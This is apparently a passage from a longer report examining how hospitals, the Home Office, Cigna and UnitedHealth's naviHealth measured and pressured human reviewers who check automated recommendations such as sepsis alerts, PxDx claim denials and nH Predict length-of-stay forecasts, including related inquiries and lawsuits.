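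There is a reasonable case for making sepsis alerts hard to override. If missing a case of sepsis does four times as much harm as treating a patient who doesn't have it, a nurse ought to be more than 80 percent sure the patient doesn't have sepsis before she ignores an alert. A doctor also brings knowledge, and in Hart's case a doctor found the better treatment, but only because he or she happened to be within earshot. A rule that requires a doctor's approval makes it much harder for a nurse to override an alert when no doctor is nearby and nobody answers the page. The rule is also the same whether unnecessary treatment would be a nuisance to the patient or could be fatal.

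A hospital can also force nurses to examine every case. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. That removes the temptation to skip the first step. But Mitchell estimates that about half the alerts are false, and says that checking them takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. (Kaiser says that its monitoring tools are rigorously tested and that care teams make the decisions.)

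### Should a reviewer have to give reasons?

A written explanation is the mildest of these burdens and the easiest to defend. Without one, nobody can check later whether a decision was reasonable. Bolt's inspectors tried to check 409 visa decisions using the documents on file, and couldn't tell whether 81 of them were reasonable. In one case, an officer had refused a man's application to join his wife, partly because of discrepancies between her payslips and her bank statements. The file held 93 pages of social media messages and call records but no payslips or bank statements. The man had a right of appeal, but nobody hearing the appeal could have checked the discrepancies from the file.

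When an officer explains a decision, a manager can also correct a mistake in it before it does harm. One Croydon officer refused a woman's settlement application partly because she had not shown that she and her husband had ever met. The reviewing manager looked up her earlier visa applications, found that she had visited him several times since 2011, and had the officer remove that ground, though the refusal stood for other reasons.

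Reviewers' reasons for disagreeing also help the people who maintain the software. The Home Office updated its streaming tool partly in response to officers' feedback. A developer learns very little from a log that records only that a nurse overrode a sepsis alert. If the nurse adds that the patient was on dialysis, the developer can see what information the model should have used.

These are all reasons to explain decisions in general, including agreements. An applicant refused in line with a Red rating needs an explanation as much as one refused despite a Green rating. Legal representatives of migrants complained, in a statement published by Privacy International, that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons.

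That supports Darapaneni and colleagues' recommendation to ask for reasons for agreement too. If both explanations take equally long to write, the writing no longer adds to the extra work of disagreeing. If the explanations must also cite the evidence, the reviewer has to open the file even to agree, so accepting the recommendation no longer spares her the effort of reading it.

Since 2012, Home Office guidance had told visa officers to record why they approved a visa, including details such as the applicant's job, salary and bank balance, with mixed results. Bolt's inspectors read the notes on 80 approved visit visas, 40 from each of two offices. In Croydon, 25 of the 40 were incomplete or generic, and 13 used the same template with slight variations. The template included the tool's rating, "Streamed Green", and a statement that the officer was satisfied with the evidence. One note recorded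 that an officer had completed extra checks on an Amber application, but nobody had done them.

A template like this takes seconds to paste, so it once again takes almost no effort to agree. Croydon staff said their local instructions were to use the template. The Home Office first replied that in low-risk cases officers only had to confirm that they were satisfied, and later said that no local instructions existed.

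None of the 40 notes sampled from Istanbul was incomplete or generic, and time pressure does not explain why they were better than Croydon's. Istanbul's officers averaged between 72 and 117 visit decisions a day in the months the sample came from, while Croydon's averaged between 34 and 59. The comparison is rough because the two offices handled different mixes of applications. Istanbul had nearly all its managers in post and had help with clerical work. Croydon was short of managers, and its staff said they rarely got feedback on poor notes.

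Writing full reasons for every agreement would still take a lot of time. Croydon approved about 13,000 Green visit applications in those two months, and two extra minutes on each would have added some 435 hours of work. An office could instead ask for full reasons on a random tenth of agreements, chosen after the officer has decided, so that she cannot know which files she will have to explain. Its benchmarks would also have to allow time for writing the reasons. Otherwise, officers would have an incentive to skip them, just as Croydon's officers had an incentive to skip the photocopying.

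## How fast do an insurer's doctors sign off denials, and what are they scored on?

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Software had picked out those claims. The two outlets later reported on Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who risked being fired for working too slowly. Her case provides much better evidence about how Cigna scored its doctors, but the denials she reviewed came from nurses rather than software.

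### From billing code to signed denial

Cigna calls the software process PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis." It begins after a patient has had a test or treatment and the doctor's office has billed for it. Cigna's public fact sheet and the ProPublica investigation agree on most of the steps:

1. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure. For a vitamin D test, the list has more than 200 diagnosis codes.
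2. Software compares the codes on the bill with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
3. If they don't match, the software flags the claim as medically unnecessary and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
4. The medical director signs the denial.
5. Cigna sends out a denial letter. The patient can appeal, or the doctor's office can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code.

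Accounts differ on what the medical director does before signing. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed denials in batches without ever seeing the patient's records. One former Cigna doctor said signing fifty denials took ten seconds. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whose team built the system after Cigna recruited him in 2010, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

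Cigna told ProPublica it was incorrect to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, the company said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. Cigna's list doesn't mention the patient's medical records, so its account is closer to ProPublica's than it sounds.

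Cigna also says that PxDx is software but not artificial intelligence or an algorithm, both in a public statement (Cigna, 2023) and in its answer to a lawsuit (Cigna, 2025). PxDx is much simpler than a length-of-stay forecast, since it only looks up pairs of codes. But it sends a doctor a proposed denial, and Cigna says that a doctor reviews every mismatch, so the doctor is reviewing an automated recommendation.

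### Why the denials had to be cheap

Muney explained the system to ProPublica in terms of expense. Ordinarily a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, and former executives said that denying a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars. For a cheap test, it made more sense to pay the bill. PxDx let Cigna turn down such claims without the expense of a review. (Muney said his group had earlier built something similar at UnitedHealthcare, which did not directly address whether it uses such a system.)

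In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list, after years of paying every claim for it without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. It also acknowledged that the denials would annoy customers and might leave them with bigger bills. Cigna added the test. If an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars, denying these claims the ordinary way would have lost money. The savings depended on doctors spending almost no time on each claim, so a doctor who opened every file would have defeated the system's purpose even if she signed every denial.

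Muney argues that Cigna had a right to deny these claims, that some of the care was unnecessary or even harmful, and that reviewing each claim by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. This is a good argument if a mismatch nearly always means the patient didn't need the test. But Cigna says in its fact sheet that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and have it paid automatically, so some mismatches presumably reflect how the office filled in the bill.

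Others depend on facts that no billing code would show. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. We can't infer from one successful appeal how often PxDx was wrong. A closer look at the file might not have helped, since the second Cigna doctor cited van Terheyden's records and still upheld the denial.

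### Where the 1.2 seconds comes from

ProPublica attributed the 1.2-second average to internal documents, which its May 2023 follow-up article described as spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Neither article shows the calculation. Cigna says in the scheduling report that the figure is inaccurate but does not give an alternative.

The average of 1.2 seconds a claim limits how much checking the doctors can have done. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time in total. But the average doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any one claim. A doctor who scans a list of 50 flagged claims for a minute and then signs them all averages 1.2 seconds a claim, though she may have spent half of that minute on one odd case. The former doctor who said he signed fifty in ten seconds described a pace six times faster.

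Cigna's monthly scorecard for medical directors had a column headed "PxDx" that listed the number of cases each doctor had handled. ProPublica reported that one doctor had 121,000 in the first two months of 2022, another had more than 80,000 and a third had more than 63,000. Former Cigna doctors said these cases were denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

If the busiest doctor had worked eight hours a day for 40 days and done nothing but PxDx cases, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. One minute per case would have taken about 2,000 hours, more than six times what she had. So if the count is right, she can't have read most of the files, even if the 1.2-second average is wrong.

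Cigna's other replies mostly concern the scale of the process and its effect on patients. According to the fact sheet, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and Cigna automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through it, without a doctor reviewing them. Patients have already had their treatment by then, and those who used a doctor in Cigna's network shouldn't get a bill if Cigna refuses to pay. These facts help in judging the harm to patients, but to judge the reviewers we would need to know how often doctors refused to sign denials of flagged claims. Neither Cigna's fact sheet nor ProPublica's reporting gives that number.

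There is also no evidence that Cigna set an adherence target for PxDx. Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and ProPublica, responding to a complaint from the company, noted that its story never said they did. The documents show only that Cigna counted how many PxDx cases each doctor cleared and sent the doctors the results. Checking a claim would presumably have slowed a doctor down, but ProPublica does not report that any doctor got into trouble for a low PxDx count.

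### Debby Day and the four-minute case

Day got into trouble for being slow. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported her case in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, using her emails, a recorded phone call, two months of company spreadsheets and interviews with other former Cigna doctors.

Day joined Cigna in 2005 and reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. Nurses could approve payment themselves, but many states require a doctor to make the final decision on a denial. Day said the files she received from nurses in the Philippines increasingly contained mistakes. In one, the nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. In another, a nurse recommended denying a neck ultrasound for a patient with a hip injury. Day caught these errors by reading the records,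 and she cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues.

Nurses prepared these denials, so Day's case isn't evidence of how doctors respond to software. But she faced the same choice as a reviewer who works with software. She could approve a decision that was already prepared or take the time to find out what was wrong with it. If Cigna had replaced the nurses with a program and kept the same time limits, disagreeing would have slowed her down just as much.

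Every month, Cigna sent more than 70 doctors a dashboard that let them compare their output. The dashboards for January and February 2022 listed a handle time of four minutes for a prior authorization, an insurer's advance approval of an expensive procedure or medicine. The handle time was two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for hospital discharge decisions.

Each doctor also had a percentage score. Cigna wouldn't say how it calculated the score, so Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula from the spreadsheets:

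score = (number of cases × handle time, added up over each type of case) / time worked

The formula reproduced the scores of 87 percent of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. If a doctor works 140 hours in a month, all on prior authorizations, and spends six minutes on each, she reviews 1,400 cases. She gets credit for four minutes per case, or 5,600 of the 8,400 minutes she worked, so she scores 67 percent.

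| Minutes spent per case | Cases in 140 hours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,800 | 133% |
| 4 | 2,100 | 100% |
| 5.7 | 1,470 | 70% |
| 6 | 1,400 | 67% |
| 10 | 840 | 40% |

In October 2020, Cigna put Day on a performance improvement plan that required her to raise her score to at least 70 percent, slightly below the median for medical directors. If she failed, the company could fire her. (The formula comes from the 2022 dashboards, so applying it to her plan assumes that Cigna had not changed the calculation since 2020.)

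The doctor who scores 67 percent could reach 70 by saving about 17 seconds a case, but some cases take far longer than others. Suppose she needs four minutes to sign a denial that a nurse has prepared, and 24 minutes to investigate one that looks wrong. She gets four minutes of credit either way, even if she catches a mistake. To score 70 percent, she can investigate only about one case in twelve. If one in six looks wrong, she has to sign half of those without investigating, because investigating them all would lower her score to 55 percent.

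Day complained to her managers that the metrics ignored the quality of decisions. She said she and others had asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them. In a recorded call, her supervisor said nobody was asking her not to do quality work, but that they needed to raise her productivity and had little time to do it.

### What did the score measure?

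Cigna disputes most of this account, starting with the term "productivity score."

| | Day, other former doctors and the reporters | Cigna |
|---|---|---|
| Handle time | The most time a doctor should spend on a case | The average time doctors took |
| Score | How fast a doctor clears cases | The time spent on medical judgment compared with other work, such as meetings |
| Use of the dashboard | Managers used it to evaluate doctors | Mainly for planning staff numbers, though managers might discuss it with an outlier |
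| Pay | Output affected raises, bonuses and stock awards | Pay is not tied to denials or handle time |

Cigna's explanation of the score is hard to reconcile with the numbers. If the score measured the share of a doctor's time spent on medical decisions, it wouldn't depend on how fast she worked and couldn't exceed 100 percent. But some doctors on the dashboard scored higher than that. Cigna replied that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that their formula might be too, but didn't explain what was wrong with either.

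Cigna's correspondence also suggests that managers used the score to judge individual doctors. In a 2019 email, Day's boss told her that "transaction volume" was one of the factors in deciding raises, bonuses and stock awards. Rucker and Armstrong identify this as the dashboard metric that resembles a productivity score. When Day appealed to human resources about her improvement plan, an employee replied that her supervisor had metrics to which he "must hold everyone." Cigna's statement about pay doesn't quite contradict the email, because a doctor's bonus could depend on how many cases she clears but not on how many she denies.

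The other evidence of how doctors coped is testimony. Day said some colleagues denied requests quickly to keep up. Two other former medical directors, whom the reporters found independently of her, also said they took the dashboard as a sign that Cigna valued speed. Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee whose views did not represent those of its doctors, and said it had found no wrongdoing when she complained internally. Cigna also said the dashboard had caused "inadvertent confusion" and that the company was reassessing its use. Day was never fired and retired in 2022. In February of that year, a quarter of her peers scored lower than she did.

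### Is it quicker to deny or to approve?

Cigna argues that pressure to work fast can't encourage denials, because approving everything would be far quicker. It says a doctor who denies a request has to examine the clinical data more closely and draft a letter, and may also need to consult a senior colleague or call the patient's doctor.

Day replied that the nurse had already written the denial, so the doctor only had to copy and paste the text. She and another former medical director said people at Cigna called this "click and close." A former medical director who asked not to be named also said that denying was far quicker than approving, and that doctors with too much work sometimes had to accept what the nurse had written. Cigna said it was unaware of the term, did not allow doctors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations, and would not tolerate such behavior.

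Both sides could be right about different files. If a doctor starts from scratch, a denial probably takes longer, since she has to justify it. But nurses could approve the easy requests themselves, so many of the files that reached Day already had a denial attached. To approve one of those, she first had to work out why the nurse was wrong. Where the nurse was only unsure, Cigna may be right, and a doctor in a hurry might approve a treatment she should have questioned.

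Records of how long doctors took on each approval and each denial of a nurse-prepared case would do much to settle the question. The handle times that Rucker and Armstrong report don't help, because they are given by type of request, not by the doctor's decision.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

In May 2023, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for its legal analyses of PxDx, the number of claims each medical director had denied, and how often appeals had overturned those denials. ProPublica reported that insurance regulators in several states also wanted to examine PxDx and that two health insurance accreditors had opened investigations. By April 2024, according to Rucker and Armstrong, Cigna had given the committee some details and the committee's chair was still monitoring the situation. The Labor Department, which regulates many employer-sponsored health plans, was still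 examining such practices.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, seeking to represent everyone whose claims it denied in this way. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, they argue that the company promised decisions by doctors but let doctors rubber-stamp the output of PxDx. Cigna replies that the plaintiffs misunderstand the process and that its doctors could and would reverse a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the test was necessary.

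Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed in March 2025. He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits, Bloomberg Government reported in *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three of them, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. But he let other plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interests and had competed unfairly. Courthouse News, in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), linked that decision to Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

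In its answer to the complaint, Cigna admits that it has used PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary, and that it denied some drug tests for one remaining plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, after a PxDx review. It denies that its decisions broke the law.

In August 2026, the parties dropped another plaintiff, Abdulhussein Abbas, through a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). That left Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, and only Dababneh still has an unfair-competition claim. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Lawyers for both sides were sharing witnesses with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. They scheduled the deposition of Cigna's last corporate representative for October 13–15, 2026, and asked the judge to give the plaintiffs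 until October 29 to request class certification. The court's existing schedule sets the trial for November 30, 2027.

The plaintiffs say they plan to gather evidence on why Cigna adopted PxDx, how many claims it denied, what it told its members and how much money it gained. Their plans do not mention how Cigna scored its doctors. A jury could therefore decide whether the doctors reviewed the claims properly without deciding whether the monthly scorecard discouraged them from doing so.

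## What happened when an insurer told staff to stay close to an algorithm's forecast?

In 2023, managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, set a target for the staff who oversee older patients' stays in nursing homes. Each employee had to keep their patients' total days in nursing homes within 1 percent of the total forecast by an algorithm. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, found the target in internal documents. The target measured adherence to the algorithm, whereas Cigna's scorecard measured how fast doctors worked.

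The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth is the largest of these insurers. naviHealth also manages nursing home care for other insurers, including Humana.

### How nH Predict makes a forecast

The algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people who have left the hospital get daily nursing or therapy. Ross and Herman describe a case manager running it for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. She typed in his diagnoses and answered questions from drop-down menus, such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon and whether he could understand a newspaper. The software compared him with similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and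 within minutes forecast a stay of 17 days.

A past patient's length of stay is a poor guide to how long he needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that people also leave nursing homes because they can't pay or their insurance is bad. A naviHealth spokesperson said the database includes other Medicare Advantage members. If it includes stays that an insurer cut short, nH Predict has learned from earlier denials, as the insurer's model did in the example of the man with the broken hip. The company wouldn't describe the database in more detail, and by 2023 it had published no study of the forecasts' accuracy. Several former employees found the tool useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but objected to how managers applied it.

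### Who could give a patient more time?

Case managers, whom naviHealth calls care coordinators, are mostly nurses and therapists. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a coordinator may approve further coverage but not deny it. If she can't tell whether a patient still needs the care, she refers the case to a medical director, who reviews it individually. The company has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

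Officially, coordinators could easily override a forecast that was too short, because they could approve more days themselves and only a doctor could refuse them. But former employees said they had to ask for extensions, doctors turned down most of their requests, and managers questioned whether employees who kept asking needed retraining. naviHealth also told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date forecast.

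In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that doctors were cutting off patients whom they had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told the staff that one doctor who kept overturning their recommendations wasn't necessarily reading everything they wrote. (A senior manager later said that the company knew of no such complaints and that it trains its doctors to read the whole file.)

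Until November 2023, written rules also required coordinators to send most admission requests from permanent nursing home residents straight to a doctor instead of approving them themselves. A current and a former employee told Ross and Herman that the doctors almost always denied these requests. naviHealth disputed this and said such cases were complex enough to need a doctor.

### What a 1 percent margin allows

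In 2019, nH Predict forecast that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. If naviHealth had applied its later 1 percent target to each patient separately, her stay could have differed from that forecast by only about four hours, which would in effect have fixed the date she had to leave.

But the target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. Ross and Herman give the example of ten patients with 100 forecast days among them, who could stay no more than 101 days in total. The case manager with the 17-day forecast had 27 patients. If her forecasts averaged 17 days, they would total 459 days, and the 1 percent margin would be about four and a half days. She could not give one patient an extra week unless somebody else left early. In 2022 the margin had been 3 percent, or almost 14 days for the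 same patients, which would have covered the extra week.

Unlike an agreement rate, which counts every override, a target calculated this way lets long and short stays cancel out. A case manager who kept five patients a week longer than forecast and sent five home a week earlier than forecast would appear to have followed the forecasts perfectly. If the target is only an upper limit, as the example suggests, nobody is penalized for stays that are shorter than forecast.

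Averaging may sound fair, since patients who need more time than forecast should balance those who need less. With a margin of 1 percent, they often won't. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but the stay a patient really needs differs from the forecast with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager who gives every patient exactly the right number of days will still go over the limit this often:

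| Patients counted | 3% margin | 1% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 37% | 46% |
| 300 | 13% | 36% |

The eight-day figure is invented, and more accurate forecasts would make the percentages smaller. But a case manager with 27 patients could do her job perfectly and still miss the 1 percent target almost half the time, so to be reasonably sure of meeting it, she would have to find days to cut.

The 2023 document also said the calculation included "short stays," which happen when patients soon return to the hospital or choose to recover at home. The 2022 document didn't mention them. If the earlier target left them out, the change from 3 percent to 1 percent was less drastic than it looks, because short stays bring the total down. But including them has the perverse effect that a patient who goes back to the hospital on day 3 of a 17-day forecast frees up 14 days for the case manager's other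 patients.

A naviHealth spokesperson did not dispute that the target existed. She said it was based on company-wide data, the company didn't apply it to any individual patient's care, and missing it only led supervisors to look more closely at why. Chance would hardly affect a company-wide total. But the target was also one of a case manager's personal goals for 2023, and a presentation tracked a group of case managers against it each month. The group met the target early in the year but had gone above it by the summer.

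### What happened to staff who missed it?

Former case managers said that anyone who missed the length-of-stay target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth had put on a performance plan, said the company fired her in the spring of 2023. She had missed the target and other goals and had also filed documents late, which she blamed on her caseload, so we can't tell whether the company would have fired her over the target alone. UnitedHealth said that it looks at many factors and does not judge employees solely on how closely they follow the forecast, which is compatible with her account.

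One of Lynch's patients was a 78-year-old man who had had knee surgery and could not yet climb the stairs at home when his forecast date arrived. A manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. The nursing home's rehabilitation director said this wasn't safe. By Lynch's own account, though, Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay, so overriding the forecast might have been wrong even without a target.

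Appeals were another problem for case managers. Former case managers said that when a patient appealed, their supervisors wanted to know what they could have done to get the patient out on time. Lynch's supervisor told her that her patients were appealing too often. An appeal typically added several days to a stay, so it presumably hurt her length-of-stay figure too. naviHealth said it asks about the reasons for appeals to improve its services.

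There are good reasons to get patients home sooner. Most people prefer to be there, and a former coordinator who supported the algorithm noted that they run less risk of infection at home. Nursing homes had also long made money by keeping patients for as long as possible. But a target for total days rewards a case manager equally for cutting a week of needless care and for cutting a week that someone needs to learn to walk again.

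### Can a guide also be a rule?

UnitedHealth has consistently said that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not decide coverage. In its court filing, UnitedHealth Group calls it a "care support tool." The company told STAT that it was false to claim that naviHealth uses a tool to deny care or gives its employees incentives to do so. Medical directors make every denial, it said, and they apply Medicare's criteria. (Medicare's regulators say that a forecast alone cannot justify ending coverage.)

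Most of this could be true even if the target worked as the former employees describe. A medical director who signs every denial still depends on the case manager to assemble the records and recommend whether to continue care. If the case manager keeps quiet because of her target, the doctor may never see the best argument for a longer stay. The target could therefore have influenced the decision even if, as UnitedHealth says, a doctor makes it.

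People also had reasons besides the target to follow the forecasts. Frances Walter's insurer stopped paying on her 17th day, although notes from that month showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day forecast as one reason she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care. Her case began in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and three years before the 3 percent target, and her insurer was a different company. It suggests that doctors could rely on a forecast even without a known target to meet, perhaps because of automation bias or because the insurer wanted to save money.

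Former employees say the change came when UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020. One said that staff had used the algorithm to anticipate how long a patient would stay, but after the purchase they had to meet its predicted date or face consequences.

### The Senate's numbers

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined the Medicare Advantage insurers UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of company documents and found that the share of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) requests UnitedHealthcare denied rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care was almost the same in 2022 as in 2019.

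The figures can't establish that nH Predict or the 1 percent target caused this rise. They cover refusals to admit patients to a facility, whereas the target concerned how long admitted patients stayed. They also end in 2022, the year before naviHealth tightened the margin to 1 percent.

Another difficulty is that UnitedHealthcare's denials also rose steeply at two types of facility where, UnitedHealth told a court, naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. These are inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the sickest patients. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the people suing the company offered no evidence that nH Predict is used at either. The last column of the table below is calculated from the subcommittee's denial rates and numbers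 of requests.

| UnitedHealthcare requests | Denied in 2020 | Denied in 2022 | Additional denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 4.1% | 12.6% | about 26,200 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 41.8% | 71.4% | about 18,700 |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 50.9% | 83.7% | about 3,400 |
| All three | 10.9% | 22.7% | about 48,300 |

So nearly half of the additional denials were for places where UnitedHealth says nobody uses the algorithm. Something else, such as naviHealth's rules about which requests had to go to a doctor, must have contributed.

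It isn't clear whether nH Predict played a part in admissions to skilled nursing facilities. Notes in a January 2022 presentation described a coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient was still in the hospital, to determine the best placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that if the notes meant the algorithm made admission decisions, they were wrong. A current and a former employee told Ross and Herman that staff used the algorithm to screen admission requests, and the current employee said this stopped in the summer of 2023.

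Humana, which had worked with naviHealth since 2017, is a useful comparison. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities fell from 7.1 percent in 2019 to 6.3 percent in 2022. Hiring naviHealth evidently doesn't have to raise an insurer's denials, although the two insurers may have used the company differently.

### Two other tools at UnitedHealthcare

The subcommittee also found that a different UnitedHealthcare program, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, had shortened reviews by six to ten minutes on average. The program points a nurse or doctor to the relevant evidence in a request, which the reviewer still had to verify. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse. If the program finds the right page in a 300-page file, the reviewer may decide both faster and better, but she may also stop reading the rest of the file.

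Another program sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. In tests, reviewers who used it worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes of an internal meeting in April 2021, denials rose because the program found evidence against coverage that the original review had missed. This may have made reviews more accurate, but to find out, the company would also have had to check how often reviewers using the program missed evidence in favor of coverage. The subcommittee noted that the minutes didn't indicate that the program had replaced clinicians in making denials.

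### The subcommittee's remedy

In its third recommendation, the subcommittee addresses pressure on reviewers to accept software's recommendations without scrutiny. It asks Medicare's regulators to make insurers disclose how they use predictive technology in deciding requests. It also wants each insurer's internal committee on these reviews to write rules ensuring that the technology does not influence reviewers' decisions.

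The second half would be hard to apply, because there is no point in giving a reviewer a forecast that doesn't influence her. A narrower rule could forbid insurers to score staff on how closely they follow a forecast, but neither proposal mentions performance goals. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also cites STAT's reporting as its source for UnitedHealth's performance goals, so its report shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the target. The subcommittee concludes that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to show up in official communications, but naviHealth's target was in writing.

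A year later, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked UnitedHealthcare what it had done since the report to keep predictive technology from unduly influencing clinicians. His letter for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) also warned about WISeR, a pilot program that Medicare planned to start in 2026. The program would use AI to help bring prior authorization to traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which had rarely required it. The government had invited insurers like UnitedHealthcare to take part. Reviewers in such a program could face much the same pressure if their employers earn more by refusing requests, or if Medicare checks approvals more carefully than refusals.

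### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 for using nH Predict to deny care. They hope to represent everyone in its Medicare Advantage plans who lost benefits that way. On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the federal court in Minnesota let part of the case go ahead (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). He dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

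UnitedHealth wanted to settle first whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split the case that way. In March 2026 she went further and ordered the company to hand over documents in six of the seven categories that the plaintiffs had asked about, according to Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. (UnitedHealth had by then renamed naviHealth "Home & Community Care.")

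One category of records that the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce was employee incentives, which the plaintiffs' plans in the Cigna lawsuit leave out. UnitedHealth must produce records of evaluations, pay and discipline for post-acute care coordinators and medical directors, although it had offered documents about medical directors only. The records must go back to November 2017, about 20 months before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare how it managed staff before and after. The plaintiffs may also learn how many people naviHealth disciplined over the target and whether it ever excused a case manager whose patients were unusually sick.

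InsuranceNewsNet reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that UnitedHealth could not collect nearly nine years of records by the end of March, and Elkins gave it until April 29. The District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August, the two sides were arguing over the plaintiffs' claim that members overpaid for their insurance if an algorithm made decisions that the company had promised to leave to clinicians. UnitedHealth wanted to add the defense that courts can't second-guess rates set under government regulation, and the plaintiffs objected in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that it had waited too long.

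## What were caseworkers measured on in automated welfare debt and fraud programmes?

naviHealth let its case managers approve more days than nH Predict forecast, then held the extra days against them. A welfare agency can be more direct and forbid its caseworkers to change the software's result. Such a ban is easy to confuse with a performance target, but the two work differently.

Suppose a caseworker can see that the software has charged a man with a debt he doesn't owe. If her employer counts the debts she raises, she can cancel this one, but it won't add to her total. If her employer scores how well her decisions match the system's, cancelling the debt will go down as a mistake. And if a rule has removed her discretion, she can't cancel it at all, however her employer scores her. (A target for cases closed is milder than a target for debts raised, because cancelling a debt also closes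 the case. It penalizes her only if cancelling takes longer.)

There is direct evidence, including a leaked memo, that rules removed caseworkers' discretion. The evidence for targets is mainly testimony from Australia. The evidence that any of these agencies scored caseworkers on whether their decisions matched the system's is a single line in an anonymous letter whose accuracy the agency denied.

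### A year's pay in 26 equal parts

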